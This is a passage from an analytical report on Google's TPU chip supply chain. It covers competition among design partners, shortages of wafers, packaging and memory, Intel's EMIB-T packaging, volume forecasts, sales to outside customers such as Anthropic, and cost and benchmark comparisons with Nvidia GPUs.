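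The warrant has a modest effect on Google's incentives. Marvell had about 876 million shares outstanding in August, so Google would own roughly 6.3% of the company if it bought and kept every share the warrant covers. It would then recover only about six cents of each extra dollar Marvell charged it, so it would still want low prices. But the discount grows only if Google keeps ordering, which gives it a reason to stay with Marvell even when another company offers a slightly better deal.

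Marvell gives Google limited leverage over Broadcom because the two compete on only part of the list. On the June call, C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald asked Tan whether Broadcom was interested in the smaller chips that sit around an accelerator, such as those for storage. Tan said no, so Marvell's storage and memory chips take little business from Broadcom. The inference accelerators are closer to Broadcom's TPU work, and the network interface controllers could compete with its AI networking products, which earn higher margins than its TPUs. A rival in networking might save Google more per dollar spent than a rival for the TPU, but the supply assurance agreement already covers networking, possibly until 2031.

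### Does Broadcom lose share or only part of the growth?

Analysts agree that Broadcom will supply a smaller share of Google's chips, but their estimates of the drop vary, and some of their figures measure different things.

| Analyst | Forecast | What the forecast counts |
|---|---|---|
| Macquarie | Broadcom has about 95% in 2026, 80% in 2027 and 65% in 2028 | Revenue related to Google's TPUs |
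| Morgan Stanley | Broadcom keeps about 80% for the long term | The TPU market, without a clear unit |
| Morningstar | Broadcom keeps "the lion's share" for at least five years | TPU volumes |
| Counterpoint Research | Broadcom has about 60% in 2027; MediaTek has 26% in 2028 | Shipments of custom AI server chips for all customers |

TradingPedia (2026) reports the Macquarie figures, which accompanied a downgrade of Broadcom's shares in June. The Morgan Stanley figure comes from a July note in which analyst Joseph Moore called MediaTek's role "real but not disruptive". In *Broadcom*, Morningstar says it had expected Google to bring in a second source, using the term loosely for any additional supplier. Finviz's *Broadcom Set To Dominate Custom AI Chip Market* cites Counterpoint's figure for Broadcom.

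Macquarie and Morgan Stanley give the same number for 2027, and it fits other estimates. Morgan Stanley expects Broadcom to earn about $80 billion from TPUs in fiscal 2027, and MediaTek expects about $16 billion from its accelerators that year. If all of MediaTek's accelerator revenue came from TPUs, Broadcom would have 83% of the two companies' total. The forecasts differ mainly from 2028 on, when MediaTek's second chip should be in full production.

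Broadcom's TPU business could still grow under Macquarie's forecast. Its share would fall from 95% to 65% in two years, but its TPU revenue would fall only if total TPU spending grew by less than 46% over the same period. If we use the Commercial Times volumes and treat revenue shares as shares of chips, Broadcom would supply 4 million TPUs in 2027 and 4.6 million in 2028 under Macquarie's forecast. At Morgan Stanley's constant 80%, it would supply 5.6 million in 2028. Macquarie's 21% cut to its 2028 earnings forecast for Broadcom was relative to its own earlier forecast, not to 2027 earnings.

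Zhitong Finance mixes up two markets when it argues that Counterpoint's 26% for MediaTek agrees with Morgan Stanley's 80% for Broadcom. Counterpoint expects MediaTek to ship nearly 5 million TPUs in 2028 and to have 26% of all custom AI server chips, which implies a market of about 19 million chips. If those 5 million were 20% of all TPUs and Broadcom supplied the other 80%, there would be about 25 million TPUs, more than the whole market. Both forecasts can be right only if Morgan Stanley's share refers to revenue, which is possible because MediaTek would earn less per chip if Google designs the compute die and buys the memory. Google could then move a large share of its chips away from Broadcom but a smaller share of its spending.

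The longer-term evidence is mixed. GF Securities, a Chinese broker, sees Google's reported choice of MediaTek for the ninth-generation Triggerfish chip as a major change in strategy. TrendForce relays a report that MediaTek will also keep its role on the ninth-generation training chip, due in the fourth quarter of 2027. Moore replies that MediaTek's next chips depend on packaging that nobody has yet proved at the scale Google needs. He also says investors overestimated similar threats when they worried about who would design Amazon's chips.

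Broadcom has a reason to offer Google a better price if it believes a lower bid would win it some of those extra million chips, and it hardly matters to Google whether Broadcom grows.

### What AMD could add

AMD doesn't need to win a TPU design to help Google. It only has to be a bidder that the others take seriously. The gain from one more bidder gets smaller as their number grows, however. Suppose the lowest price each company would accept is equally likely to fall anywhere between $8,000 and $10,000, and that companies underbid one another until only one remains. The winner then gets a price equal to the second-lowest of those limits, which with n bidders averages

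$8,000 + $2,000 × 2 / (n + 1)

The expected price per chip is $9,333 with two bidders, $9,000 with three and $8,800 with four. If Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell are already competing for a conventional v10 chip, adding AMD as a fourth bidder would save Google about $200 a chip, or $200 million on a million chips. That is worth having, but it is less than the $333 a chip Google gained from the third bidder. The saving would be smaller if AMD's inexperience with custom AI chips made the other bidders doubt that it could do the work.

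Google would have less need of AMD for a hybrid TPU because MediaTek reportedly has one in development and Broadcom expects to build such chips too. Tan said in June that accelerators would become much more expensive as customers start "embedding CPU cores" in them. He didn't name a customer or say whose cores Broadcom would use. If Broadcom plans to charge more for this feature, a rival with good CPU designs of its own would help Google negotiate, even if Broadcom eventually got the order.

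Google already has something close to a second source for host processors. It has run TPUs with Intel's, AMD's and its own CPUs. If AMD asks too much for the next batch of EPYC processors, Google can use a different CPU in its next servers.

Google would lose much of its freedom to change suppliers if it put AMD's cores inside the TPU's package. Replacing them would mean designing a new package and possibly a new chip, and if customers had come to rely on x86 software, Intel would be the only other supplier. AMD would then have the same kind of leverage over Google that Broadcom has now.

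## Supply security: which shortages more partners can relieve

Having several design partners protects Google when one of them runs late, as MediaTek reportedly did with Zebrafish. But design partners don't run factories, so they buy wafers (the silicon discs on which a foundry prints dies), packaging and memory from largely the same few companies. When those companies are sold out, adding another partner doesn't get Google more chips.

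### The scarcest input sets the output

The number of TPUs Google can get in a year is roughly

output = min(W, P, H)

where W is the number of chips the wafers allow, P the number the packaging lines can assemble, and H the number the supply of HBM allows.

Suppose a chip has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, like the TPU 8i, and consider some invented supply figures. If Google can get 200,000 wafers with 60 good dies on each, it has enough dies for 200,000 × 60 ÷ 2 = 6 million chips (W). If it can get 40 million HBM stacks, it has enough memory for 40 million ÷ 8 = 5 million chips (H). If TSMC can package only 4 million, Google gets 4 million TPUs and has wafers and memory left over.

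| Change (millions of chips) | W | P | H | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Add a design partner that uses the same suppliers | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Add a packager with room for 1.5 million | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Add the packager and 8 million HBM stacks | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Add a design partner with its own packaging slots for 0.5 million | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

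The new packager can package 1.5 million chips but raises output by only 1 million, because the memory runs out first. A new design partner increases supply only if it brings some of the scarce input.

### Wafers, packaging, memory and substrates

TSMC can't make enough advanced wafers. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and told shareholders in June 2026 that the shortage would last a long time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (2026). In October, Wei said the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because TSMC was expanding but customers kept asking for more, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026).

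New factories will increase supply slowly. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC raised its capital budget for the year to $60–64 billion and described three more factories for its 3-nanometer process, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. It is also converting older 5-nanometer equipment. By October it had moved production at its second Arizona factory up to the third quarter of 2027 and added to its plans another 3-nanometer factory in Taiwan for the first half of 2028, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*. Neither will add much to the supply of TPUs in 2027.

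Packaging has been just as tight. TSMC packages most AI accelerators with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of 2026 CoWoS demand at about 60%, and the combined share of Broadcom and AMD at 26%. That leaves about 14% for everyone else, including MediaTek and Marvell.

TrendForce reported in December 2025 that CoWoS was fully booked and that Google had cut its 2026 target by 1 million TPUs because of limited allocation, as Tom's Hardware later recounted. This is the most direct evidence that packaging has held Google back. A new design partner that also depended on CoWoS would not have made up the shortfall.

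A few months later, design problems seem to have been the limit on at least one chip's supply. *Google Is Reportedly A Major Intel Foundry Customer* (Mujtaba) relays a report from Taiwan's Commercial Times that TSMC would raise the allocation for the "TPUv8x" from 70,000 wafers to 160,000, enough for 3.2 million packaged chips, after engineers fixed problems that had required a redesign. That is 20 chips per wafer, each up to 3,500 square millimeters. A chip that size would be about four times the largest die a foundry can print in one exposure, so these are probably packaging wafers rather than wafers of compute dies. If so, TSMC found more packaging capacity once the chip was ready, and a backup design would have been useful in the meantime.

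Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix alone had 57% of HBM revenue in the last quarter of 2025, and the bank UBS expects it to supply about 70% of the HBM4, the newest type, for Nvidia's Rubin chips in 2026. Google can reduce its dependence on any one supplier by testing memory from all three, but it must do so before finishing the chip's layout. It can also make more chips from the same amount of memory by shifting production toward chips that use fewer stacks. The 40 million stacks in the example would supply 5 million 8i chips or 6.7 million 8t chips, if the 8t has six stacks, as its capacity suggests.

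The package substrate, the layered base that connects the dies to the circuit board, gets less attention. Kuo says output of Humufish, MediaTek's next TPU, depends on substrates as well as on the new packaging method. Larger packages make substrates harder to supply because a factory cuts fewer from each panel. A 120 mm square package has 2.25 times the area of an 80 mm one.

MediaTek, Broadcom and Marvell are competing for substrates and the other three inputs, and industry sources told Liu in November 2026 that this competition would continue beyond 2028. Two of Google's partners may therefore be bidding against each other for the same packaging slots. Google gets the same number of TPUs whichever partner wins, and the bidding may raise the price it pays.

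### How Intel's EMIB works

Intel offers a way around CoWoS. In the original form of CoWoS, TSMC mounts all the dies on an interposer, a large sheet of silicon wiring, and then mounts the interposer on the substrate. Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) does without the interposer:

1. Intel makes small silicon bridges that contain dense wiring.
2. It sets the bridges into the substrate, under the places where neighboring dies will meet.
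3. It mounts the compute dies, input/output dies and HBM on top, so that each bridge lies under the edges of two neighbors.
4. Neighboring dies exchange data through the bridge. Other connections run through the substrate's ordinary wiring.

In standard EMIB, power takes a longer path around the bridge, which is a problem with newer memory that draws more current. EMIB-T, the version Google would reportedly use, has vertical connections that carry power straight up through the bridge. Intel claims they reduce voltage loss by 68–80%, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

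Small bridges waste less silicon than large interposers, because wafers are round and cutting large rectangles from them leaves a lot of scrap at the edges. Intel says it can use nearly 90% of a wafer for bridges, compared with about 60% for interposers. TSMC's newer CoWoS-L narrows the difference because it also uses small bridges. But it adds a wiring layer across the whole package, which takes more area and more manufacturing steps, according to an analyst quoted by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装*.

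The savings are less clear. The research firm Bernstein puts the cost of EMIB packaging at a few hundred dollars a chip, against $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on a chip like Nvidia's Rubin. Yet Nenni's *Could Google's Next TPU Shift Back to TSMC?* reports that Bernstein also estimated Intel would earn nearly $1 billion for every million chips it packages with EMIB-T, or almost $1,000 each. The two estimates may cover different packages or different amounts of work, but Intel could plausibly keep most of the savings, leaving Google with extra supply but not much of a discount.

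### What could go wrong with EMIB-T

The biggest risk is yield, the share of finished packages that work. Kuo reported in May that EMIB-T had reached 90% in technology validation, compared with more than 98% for ordinary chip packages in mass production. Kuo considered going from 90% to 98% harder than reaching 90%.

When a package fails, the dies and memory inside it can be lost too. Suppose the parts and assembly of a TPU cost $4,000 and nothing can be salvaged from a failure. Each working chip then costs $4,000 ÷ 0.90 = $4,444 at a 90% yield and $4,082 at 98%. The difference of about $360 could cancel much of what EMIB saves. Failures also use up scarce inputs. In the example above, memory limits Google to 5 million chips. If 1 million sets of parts go to a packager with a 90% yield, 100,000 sets are lost and output falls to 4.9 million.

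A large substrate can bend as it heats and cools, which moves the tiny contacts out of line. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in a 240 mm sample that Intel exhibited, though the sample was twice as wide as the package Intel has begun to make. They also found that EMIB-T lags CoWoS in some of the components that steady a chip's power supply. According to TrendForce, as relayed by I-Connect007, EMIB also has less bandwidth and slightly longer delays, so it appeals more to designers of custom chips than to GPU companies.

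Intel seems to be making progress. In June, SK Hynix was still testing whether its memory worked reliably in Intel's packages. At a briefing on December 4, Intel said it had validated HBM from all three makers for a package of about 120 × 120 mm. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) notes that customers can choose among the suppliers while designing a chip but can't swap one supplier's memory for another's in a finished chip. Intel also said its substrate yield was ahead of its year-end target, according to *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026), but it did not disclose what share of finished packages work.

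### Has Google chosen Intel?

Reports that Google would use EMIB date from November 2025, when TrendForce linked it to the ninth-generation TPU. Kuo and the Commercial Times later connected EMIB to Humufish in particular. In June 2026 The Information, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Google had ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for 2028. SemiAnalysis said in July that Humufish would use EMIB-T instead of CoWoS.

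Some accounts described a larger role for Intel. TrendForce's *Intel Foundry Gains Momentum as Google Reportedly Orders 3M TPUs* (2026) described the order as one for manufacturing the chips. According to Mujtaba, research analysts replied that TSMC would still make the silicon and Intel would only package it. This matters because packaging alone raises P but not W.

Neither company has publicly confirmed the order. The summary of *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) states that Google's TPU "was confirmed" to adopt EMIB but names no source. Three months later, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) called Microsoft the first company to publicly commit to the technology. Intel and Google have jointly announced other work, on Xeon processors and on custom infrastructure processing units, which take over networking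 and similar tasks from a server's CPU.

Intel said in December that its first EMIB-T customer, which it didn't name, had finished its design and that early production had begun. Google is the most likely candidate, since Nenni wrote in June that it was the only significant outside customer the industry knew of for Intel's packaging over the next two to three years. But Intel's foundry customers now also include Amazon's cloud division, Cisco and Microsoft, and Amazon and Microsoft both design AI chips.

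The timing is uncertain too. TrendForce reports in *Intel's Advanced Packaging, Led by EMIB-T, Set to Hit Its Stride* (2026) that Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, expects packaging revenue, mostly from EMIB-T, to rise in the second half of 2027, become steady in 2028 and hit its stride in 2029. Packaging 3 million TPUs in 2028 would be a lot for a business still a year from that point.

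If Intel is late, Google's fallback is CoWoS, where capacity is already short. An analyst asked Wei in October whether TSMC would step in if a competitor couldn't deliver. Wei didn't answer directly but said TSMC's first priority was to help its customers bring their products to market. TSMC has a commercial reason to help, because it is developing larger CoWoS packages and, according to Nenni, wants to win the TPU order back.

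TSMC can also affect the Intel plan before any chip reaches Intel. Kuo said in May that TSMC hadn't decided how many advanced wafers to allocate to Humufish, partly because it still wanted the packaging order and partly because it didn't want to waste scarce wafers on dies that Intel might not be able to package. Wafer supply and packaging supply therefore aren't independent, and using a second packager that TSMC doesn't trust could leave Google with fewer wafers.

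### Could Samsung or Intel make some of the silicon?

More wafers would have to come from TSMC or another foundry. According to one unconfirmed report, Samsung, which runs a foundry as well as making memory, would produce the input/output die of a v10 chip. TSMC would presumably still make the compute die, and a packager would join the two. Moving the input/output die makes sense because its high-speed links gain less from the newest process than compute circuits do.

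How much this would help depends on which process the input/output die would otherwise have used. If the die took up a fifth of the scarce TSMC silicon in each chip, moving it to Samsung would let the same number of TSMC wafers supply 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many chips. If TSMC would have made it on an older process with spare capacity, the move would not increase supply. Google would still need a compute die, a packaging slot and HBM for every TPU.

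Samsung would also become one more company that could delay the chip. Two packagers can back each other up if each can handle the same design, but a compute die from TSMC is useless without its input/output die. If each foundry independently had a 90% chance of delivering on time, Google would have an 81% chance of getting both dies on time. The company designing the links would also have to adapt them to Samsung's process.

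Intel's foundry is another possibility. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Intel announced the first outside customer for its advanced 18A process in November, without naming the customer. Mujtaba speculates that Google might move some production to Intel because of the shortages at TSMC. This would not relieve the shortages quickly, because moving a compute die between foundries means repeating much of the physical design.

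### Can a design partner bring its own capacity?

Working with MediaTek may get Google more wafers. Kuo says MediaTek was TSMC's third-largest customer for advanced processes in 2025, so TSMC can shift wafers between TPUs and MediaTek's other chips when demand changes. TSMC said in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer products, and a weak phone market could free some of MediaTek's allocation for Google. But phone chips don't use CoWoS packaging, so MediaTek's main business gives it few packaging slots. That may help explain why its next TPU is the one reportedly going to Intel for packaging.

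Broadcom has CoWoS capacity and HBM contracts, but its other customers need them too, so what Broadcom has reserved isn't necessarily available to Google.

AMD also has CoWoS capacity, which it uses for its own AI accelerators. If it earned $10,000 on each accelerator and $5,000 on each TPU, giving Google 100,000 packaging slots would reduce its profit by $500 million, unless Google made up the difference. AMD's CPUs compete for wafers too, and TSMC said in July that AI agents were adding to the demand for CPUs. AMD's chips are selling well, so it has little reason to give up capacity now.

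AMD might have spare capacity if its accelerators sold worse than expected. A v10 chip is also far enough away that AMD could reserve more capacity for it. But Google could ask Broadcom or MediaTek to do the same, and TSMC might not treat an order from AMD as new demand. TSMC says it plans capacity with its customers and their customers, so it probably knows when several design partners are ordering for Google.

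A hybrid TPU could even tighten supply, because it would also need a CPU chiplet, and stacking the chiplets with SoIC would add another production step at TSMC. AMD may not be the only partner with SoIC experience, since Mujtaba reports that Broadcom's next TPU is expected to use SoIC alongside CoWoS.

### Taiwan and the case for packaging in the United States

An earthquake, a blockade or a war could interrupt production in Taiwan, where TSMC plans 13 more advanced factories. More design partners wouldn't help, because W would fall sharply for all of them at once.

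TSMC's Arizona factories reduce this risk, but only partly if their wafers have to go to Taiwan for packaging. In *Intel Rumored to Power Google’s Next-Gen TPUs With Its EMIB Packaging*, Zuhair called the lack of domestic packaging one of the biggest bottlenecks in the American chip supply chain and described Intel as the only company then offering advanced packaging in the United States. TSMC's July investment plan for Arizona includes packaging factories, but DIGITIMES expects TSMC's first American packaging plant to open only by 2029.

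Choosing Intel doesn't guarantee that TPUs will be packaged in the United States. Intel has sites there and in Malaysia, and it hasn't announced where it will package TPUs. It plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment at its Penang complex in Malaysia over the two years from 2027. The supply chain for EMIB-T also runs through Taiwan, and Zafar reports in *Intel’s EMIB-T Packaging Pulls Two More Taiwanese Suppliers Into Google’s TPU Orbit* that more Taiwanese companies are joining it.

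Malaysia would still give Google a packaging site outside Taiwan. To keep making TPUs through a long disruption there, Google would also need enough wafers from Arizona or Japan, substrates from outside Taiwan, and HBM, most of which comes from two South Korean companies.

### How many TPUs do forecasters expect?

Estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of two, and some of the published figures count only part of the total.

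| Source | 2027 | 2028 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Times, January 2026 | 5 million | 7 million | All TPUs |
| Projection cited by The Next Web | 10 million | Not given | All TPUs |
| FundaAI, via Mujtaba | 10–11 million | Not given | All TPUs |
| Counterpoint Research | Not given | Nearly 5 million | TPUs from MediaTek |
| The Information, via Tom's Hardware | Not given | More than 3 million | TPUs packaged by Intel |
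| Commercial Times, via Mujtaba | Not given separately | 3.5 million by the end of the year | Humufish only |

For comparison, Nenni puts industry estimates for 2025 at 2 to 3 million. Tom's Hardware also mentions a Fubon Research forecast that Google will build more TPUs in 2028 than Nvidia will build AI accelerators.

The Commercial Times made its forecast for all TPUs in January, and orders have grown since, which may explain part of the gap. But a forecast of 10 million TPUs also depends on Google getting the parts. At eight HBM stacks per TPU, Google would need 80 million stacks instead of 40 million. At 20 chips per packaging wafer, it would need 500,000 wafers, about three times the allocation reported for the TPUv8x.

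The figures for Intel and Humufish are more consistent. If Intel packages 3 million TPUs in 2028, almost all of them could be Humufish, and they would make up 43% of the 7 million that the Commercial Times expects that year. Intel would then be a major source of TPUs, so if it started six months late, Google could lose about 1.5 million chips unless TSMC found the CoWoS capacity to package them.

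## The effect on Google's competition with Nvidia

Google can use its TPUs itself, rent them out or sell them. Renting and selling them puts it in competition with Nvidia, but Google also buys Nvidia's GPUs and rents them out alongside TPUs. According to Capacity's *New Google Cloud TPUs could be ‘connective tissue’ for agentic AI* (2026), it was among the first cloud companies to introduce Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has argued that large companies want a choice and can mix TPUs with Nvidia's GPUs (Fortune, 2025). A customer whose software runs only on GPUs can therefore stay with Google, but Google then pays Nvidia's margin on the hardware.

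### How many TPUs outsiders are buying

For years, outside customers could only rent TPUs. In April 2026, Alphabet said it would start selling the hardware to select customers and expected most of the revenue in 2027 (MarketBeat, 2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* lists three sales routes that Kurian described in September. Customers can rent TPUs in Google's cloud, buy systems for their own data centers, or go through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

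Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kurian called TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to the growth but gave no dollar figure (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). He also said that Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers.

The best available numbers are forecasts. In August, according to IEEE ComSoc, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley forecast TPU system sales of 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026, 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028. (The industry measures large orders by the electricity the chips use.) He put the revenue at $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. NVIDIA (2025) reported $51.2 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Four quarters at that level would be $205 billion, so TPU sales in 2027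 would be about 40% of Nvidia's data center sales two years earlier, when those sales were growing 66% a year.

Signed contracts support part of the forecast. Kurian said that all of Google's TPU inventory corresponds to contracts, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Google has to buy the parts before customers pay, which contributed to Alphabet's negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion in the quarter. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) cites one of the contracts from Alphabet's quarterly filing, a $16.8 billion deal with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake.

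### What Anthropic and others have committed to

Anthropic is the largest outside customer. Published figures for its commitments are hard to compare because they cover different chips, dates and kinds of contract.

| Date | Commitment | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 1 gigawatt, about 1 million chips | Ironwood TPUs, both bought and rented | Patel and colleagues |
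| July 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | AMD GPUs | SiliconANGLE |
| October 2026 | Up to $42 billion | A loan from Broadcom for leasing its chips | Dina |
| October 2026 | $800 billion | All the TPU and GPU contracts in Anthropic's IPO filing | Downing |

In their November 2025 article, Patel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of the million TPUs from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion, and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for an estimated $42 billion. That is about $25,000 for each purchased chip and $70,000 for each rented one. The rent includes the building, power and operation, and would cover five years at their estimate of $1.60 per chip-hour. A gigawatt of rented TPUs therefore costs far more than a gigawatt of purchased ones, so reports that give only dollars or only gigawatts can seem to conflict when they don't.

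Anthropic's AMD order is separate from any TPU commitment (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). The $800 billion in compute contracts reported by Downing (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026) also includes GPUs. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so the contracts equal about 45 years of spending at that rate. Anthropic can only honor them if it keeps growing very fast.

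Some of this demand also depends on money from the sellers. Google has invested in Anthropic, and Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease Broadcom's chips. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest. Critics have accused Nvidia of similar circular financing. Anthropic does use the chips, but its orders are weaker evidence that customers prefer TPUs than orders from companies spending their own money.

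There is less evidence about other large buyers. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues named Meta as a big TPU customer and thought deals with OpenAI, xAI and SSI, another AI lab, could follow, but gave no quantities. Meta and OpenAI are also developing their own chips with Broadcom, which could replace TPUs as easily as GPUs. Oracle has since agreed to offer TPU systems to its customers.

Nvidia has kept these customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the capacity the company will bring online for Anthropic "very significant", according to Zerodha's *Global Chatter*. Anthropic buys from Google, Nvidia and AMD at the same time, and TPU sales can grow quickly without Nvidia's sales falling.

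### How SemiAnalysis compares the costs

A chip's price is only part of what it costs to use. Total cost of ownership (TCO) also includes the rest of the server, the network, the data center, electricity and maintenance. Analysts spread all this over the chip's working life to get a cost per hour. For training, the cost of useful work is then

cost per useful operation = hourly cost / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

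where utilization is the share of its peak speed that the chip achieves on a real model.

Patel and colleagues estimated that an Ironwood costs Google about 44% less per hour than a GB200, Nvidia's pairing of GPUs with its own CPU. Ironwood's peak speed and memory bandwidth are only about 10% lower. Most of the saving comes from margins, because Nvidia earns its margin on the whole server, including the CPUs, switches and cables. An outside customer also pays Google's margin, which reduces the saving to at most 30% against the GB200 and 41% against the newer GB300.

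They then assumed that a GB300 runs at 30% utilization in training. On that assumption, a TPU would match its cost per useful operation at 15% utilization for Google and 19% for Anthropic. The savings at other utilization levels follow from those two figures.

| TPU utilization | Google's saving against the GB300 | Anthropic's saving against the GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | None | None (27% more expensive) |
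| 19% | 21% | None |
| 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 40% | 62% | 52% |

SemiAnalysis emphasized the last row, which assumes that Anthropic's engineers reach 40% on TPUs while GPU users reach 30%. If both reached the same level, Anthropic would save 37%. There is some reason to expect a difference. Patel and colleagues say that Nvidia and AMD advertise peak speeds their chips can't sustain because of power limits, and that Blackwell, Nvidia's chip generation at the time, reached only between 70% and 80% of its peak even in favorable tests. Anthropic also employs former Google compiler engineers. But the 40% is an estimate, and a lab with equally good GPU programmers could close much of the gap.

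### Did OpenAI save 30% without using a TPU?

According to the same article, OpenAI saved about 30% on its entire fleet of Nvidia hardware before deploying any TPUs, because Nvidia was worried about losing its business. If so, TPUs hold down Nvidia's prices much as a second bidder holds down Broadcom's.

However, the saving doesn't seem to be an ordinary discount. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia protects its position by investing in AI labs instead of cutting prices, since a price cut would lower its reported margins. Suppose a lab buys $100 billion of GPUs and Nvidia invests $30 billion in the lab. The lab needs only $70 billion from elsewhere, but it has given Nvidia shares in return. If those shares are worth $30 billion, the lab has sold shares at their full value and saved nothing on the GPUs. It gets a discount only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares or provides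 money that the lab couldn't have raised on similar terms.

It is also hard to show that TPUs caused the investment. Nvidia could have wanted a stake in a fast-growing customer anyway, and AMD was another alternative for OpenAI. The claim is good evidence that Nvidia will spend heavily to keep a large lab, but the 30% isn't a reliable measure of how much TPU competition lowers prices. If the threat of switching to TPUs is enough to get labs better terms from Nvidia, some of the benefit of Google's work goes to companies that never buy a TPU.

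### The September 2026 benchmark

Huang has questioned Google's performance claims and said Google hadn't submitted its chips to independent tests, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. On September 7, 2026, SemiAnalysis published what it called the first third-party inference results for Ironwood. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, using one open model, Qwen3.5 397B, with 8-bit numbers. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

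| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token in that high-volume test | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

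Ironwood was usually slower than the GPUs but cheaper per token. It did best in the high-volume test, where it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. It was only 5% faster there, so nearly all the advantage came from its lower hourly cost. The results imply hourly costs of about $1.21 for Ironwood, $1.73 for the B200 and $2.26 for the B300. These figures come from SemiAnalysis's own cost model, so the benchmark measured speed independently but not price.

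The advantage also depends on how a customer uses the chips. In the high-volume test, users waited over five seconds for the first token, which may be fine for summarizing documents overnight but not for a voice assistant. At a median response time of around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper. The $1.21 figure applies to a large lab that buys its TPUs. At the $1.60 an hour that SemiAnalysis had estimated for Anthropic's rented chips, Ironwood would cost about $0.24 per million tokens at 100 tokens a second, slightly more than an owned B200. Renting a B200 would also cost more than owning one.

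Nvidia did better when it could use features that Google's public software lacked:

- **Disaggregated serving** uses separate groups of chips for reading the prompt and generating the answer, so that engineers can tune each group for its task. A GB300 system with this feature did about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwood without it at medium response times.
- **4-bit arithmetic** is faster, with some loss of quality. Ironwood has no circuits for it, so Nvidia leads there. The TPU 8i does have them.
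- **Speculative decoding** has a small model guess several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. SemiAnalysis left it out of the main comparison because Google was still optimizing its version.

Google already uses disaggregated serving for Gemini but started preparing it for outside customers only a few months before the test. Ibarra and colleagues expect the gap to close within months. That is plausible, but Nvidia's software will improve in that time too, and the relevant comparison for new orders is now between the 8i and Vera Rubin. The benchmark also used random inputs, so it doesn't show how TPUs handle agents, which reuse a long history at every step.

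### Would more vendors make TPUs cheaper for customers?

A customer who buys a TPU from Google pays two margins on the chip, the design partner's and Google's. In the earlier example, a $4,000 chip costs Google $10,000 because the partner earns a 60% margin. Morgan Stanley assumes Google earns 30% on TPU sales, so the customer would pay about $14,300. Google and its partner would together keep 72% of that, close to Nvidia's gross margin of 73.4% in late 2025. Google's price advantage on the chip could therefore nearly vanish when it sells to outsiders, leaving mainly its lower margin on the rest of the system.

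This makes competition among design partners more valuable. If it cut the partner's margin to 50%, Google could charge about $11,400 and keep the same percentage margin. But Broadcom's margins on custom accelerators have barely changed so far, and Google could keep any saving instead of lowering its prices. Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) summarizes management as saying that TPU sales will lower the cloud division's margins in the short term, which gives Google a reason to keep the saving.

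Nvidia could also respond by cutting its own prices. Matching a 20% cut in the TPU's price would reduce its gross margin to about 67%, which is still high for a chip company. But if every customer got the same discount, Nvidia would lose about $10 billion a quarter on its late-2025 data center sales. It would probably prefer selective deals, like its investments in labs. Cheaper TPUs could therefore reduce Nvidia's profits without winning Google many more customers.

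### Would more vendors mean more TPUs?

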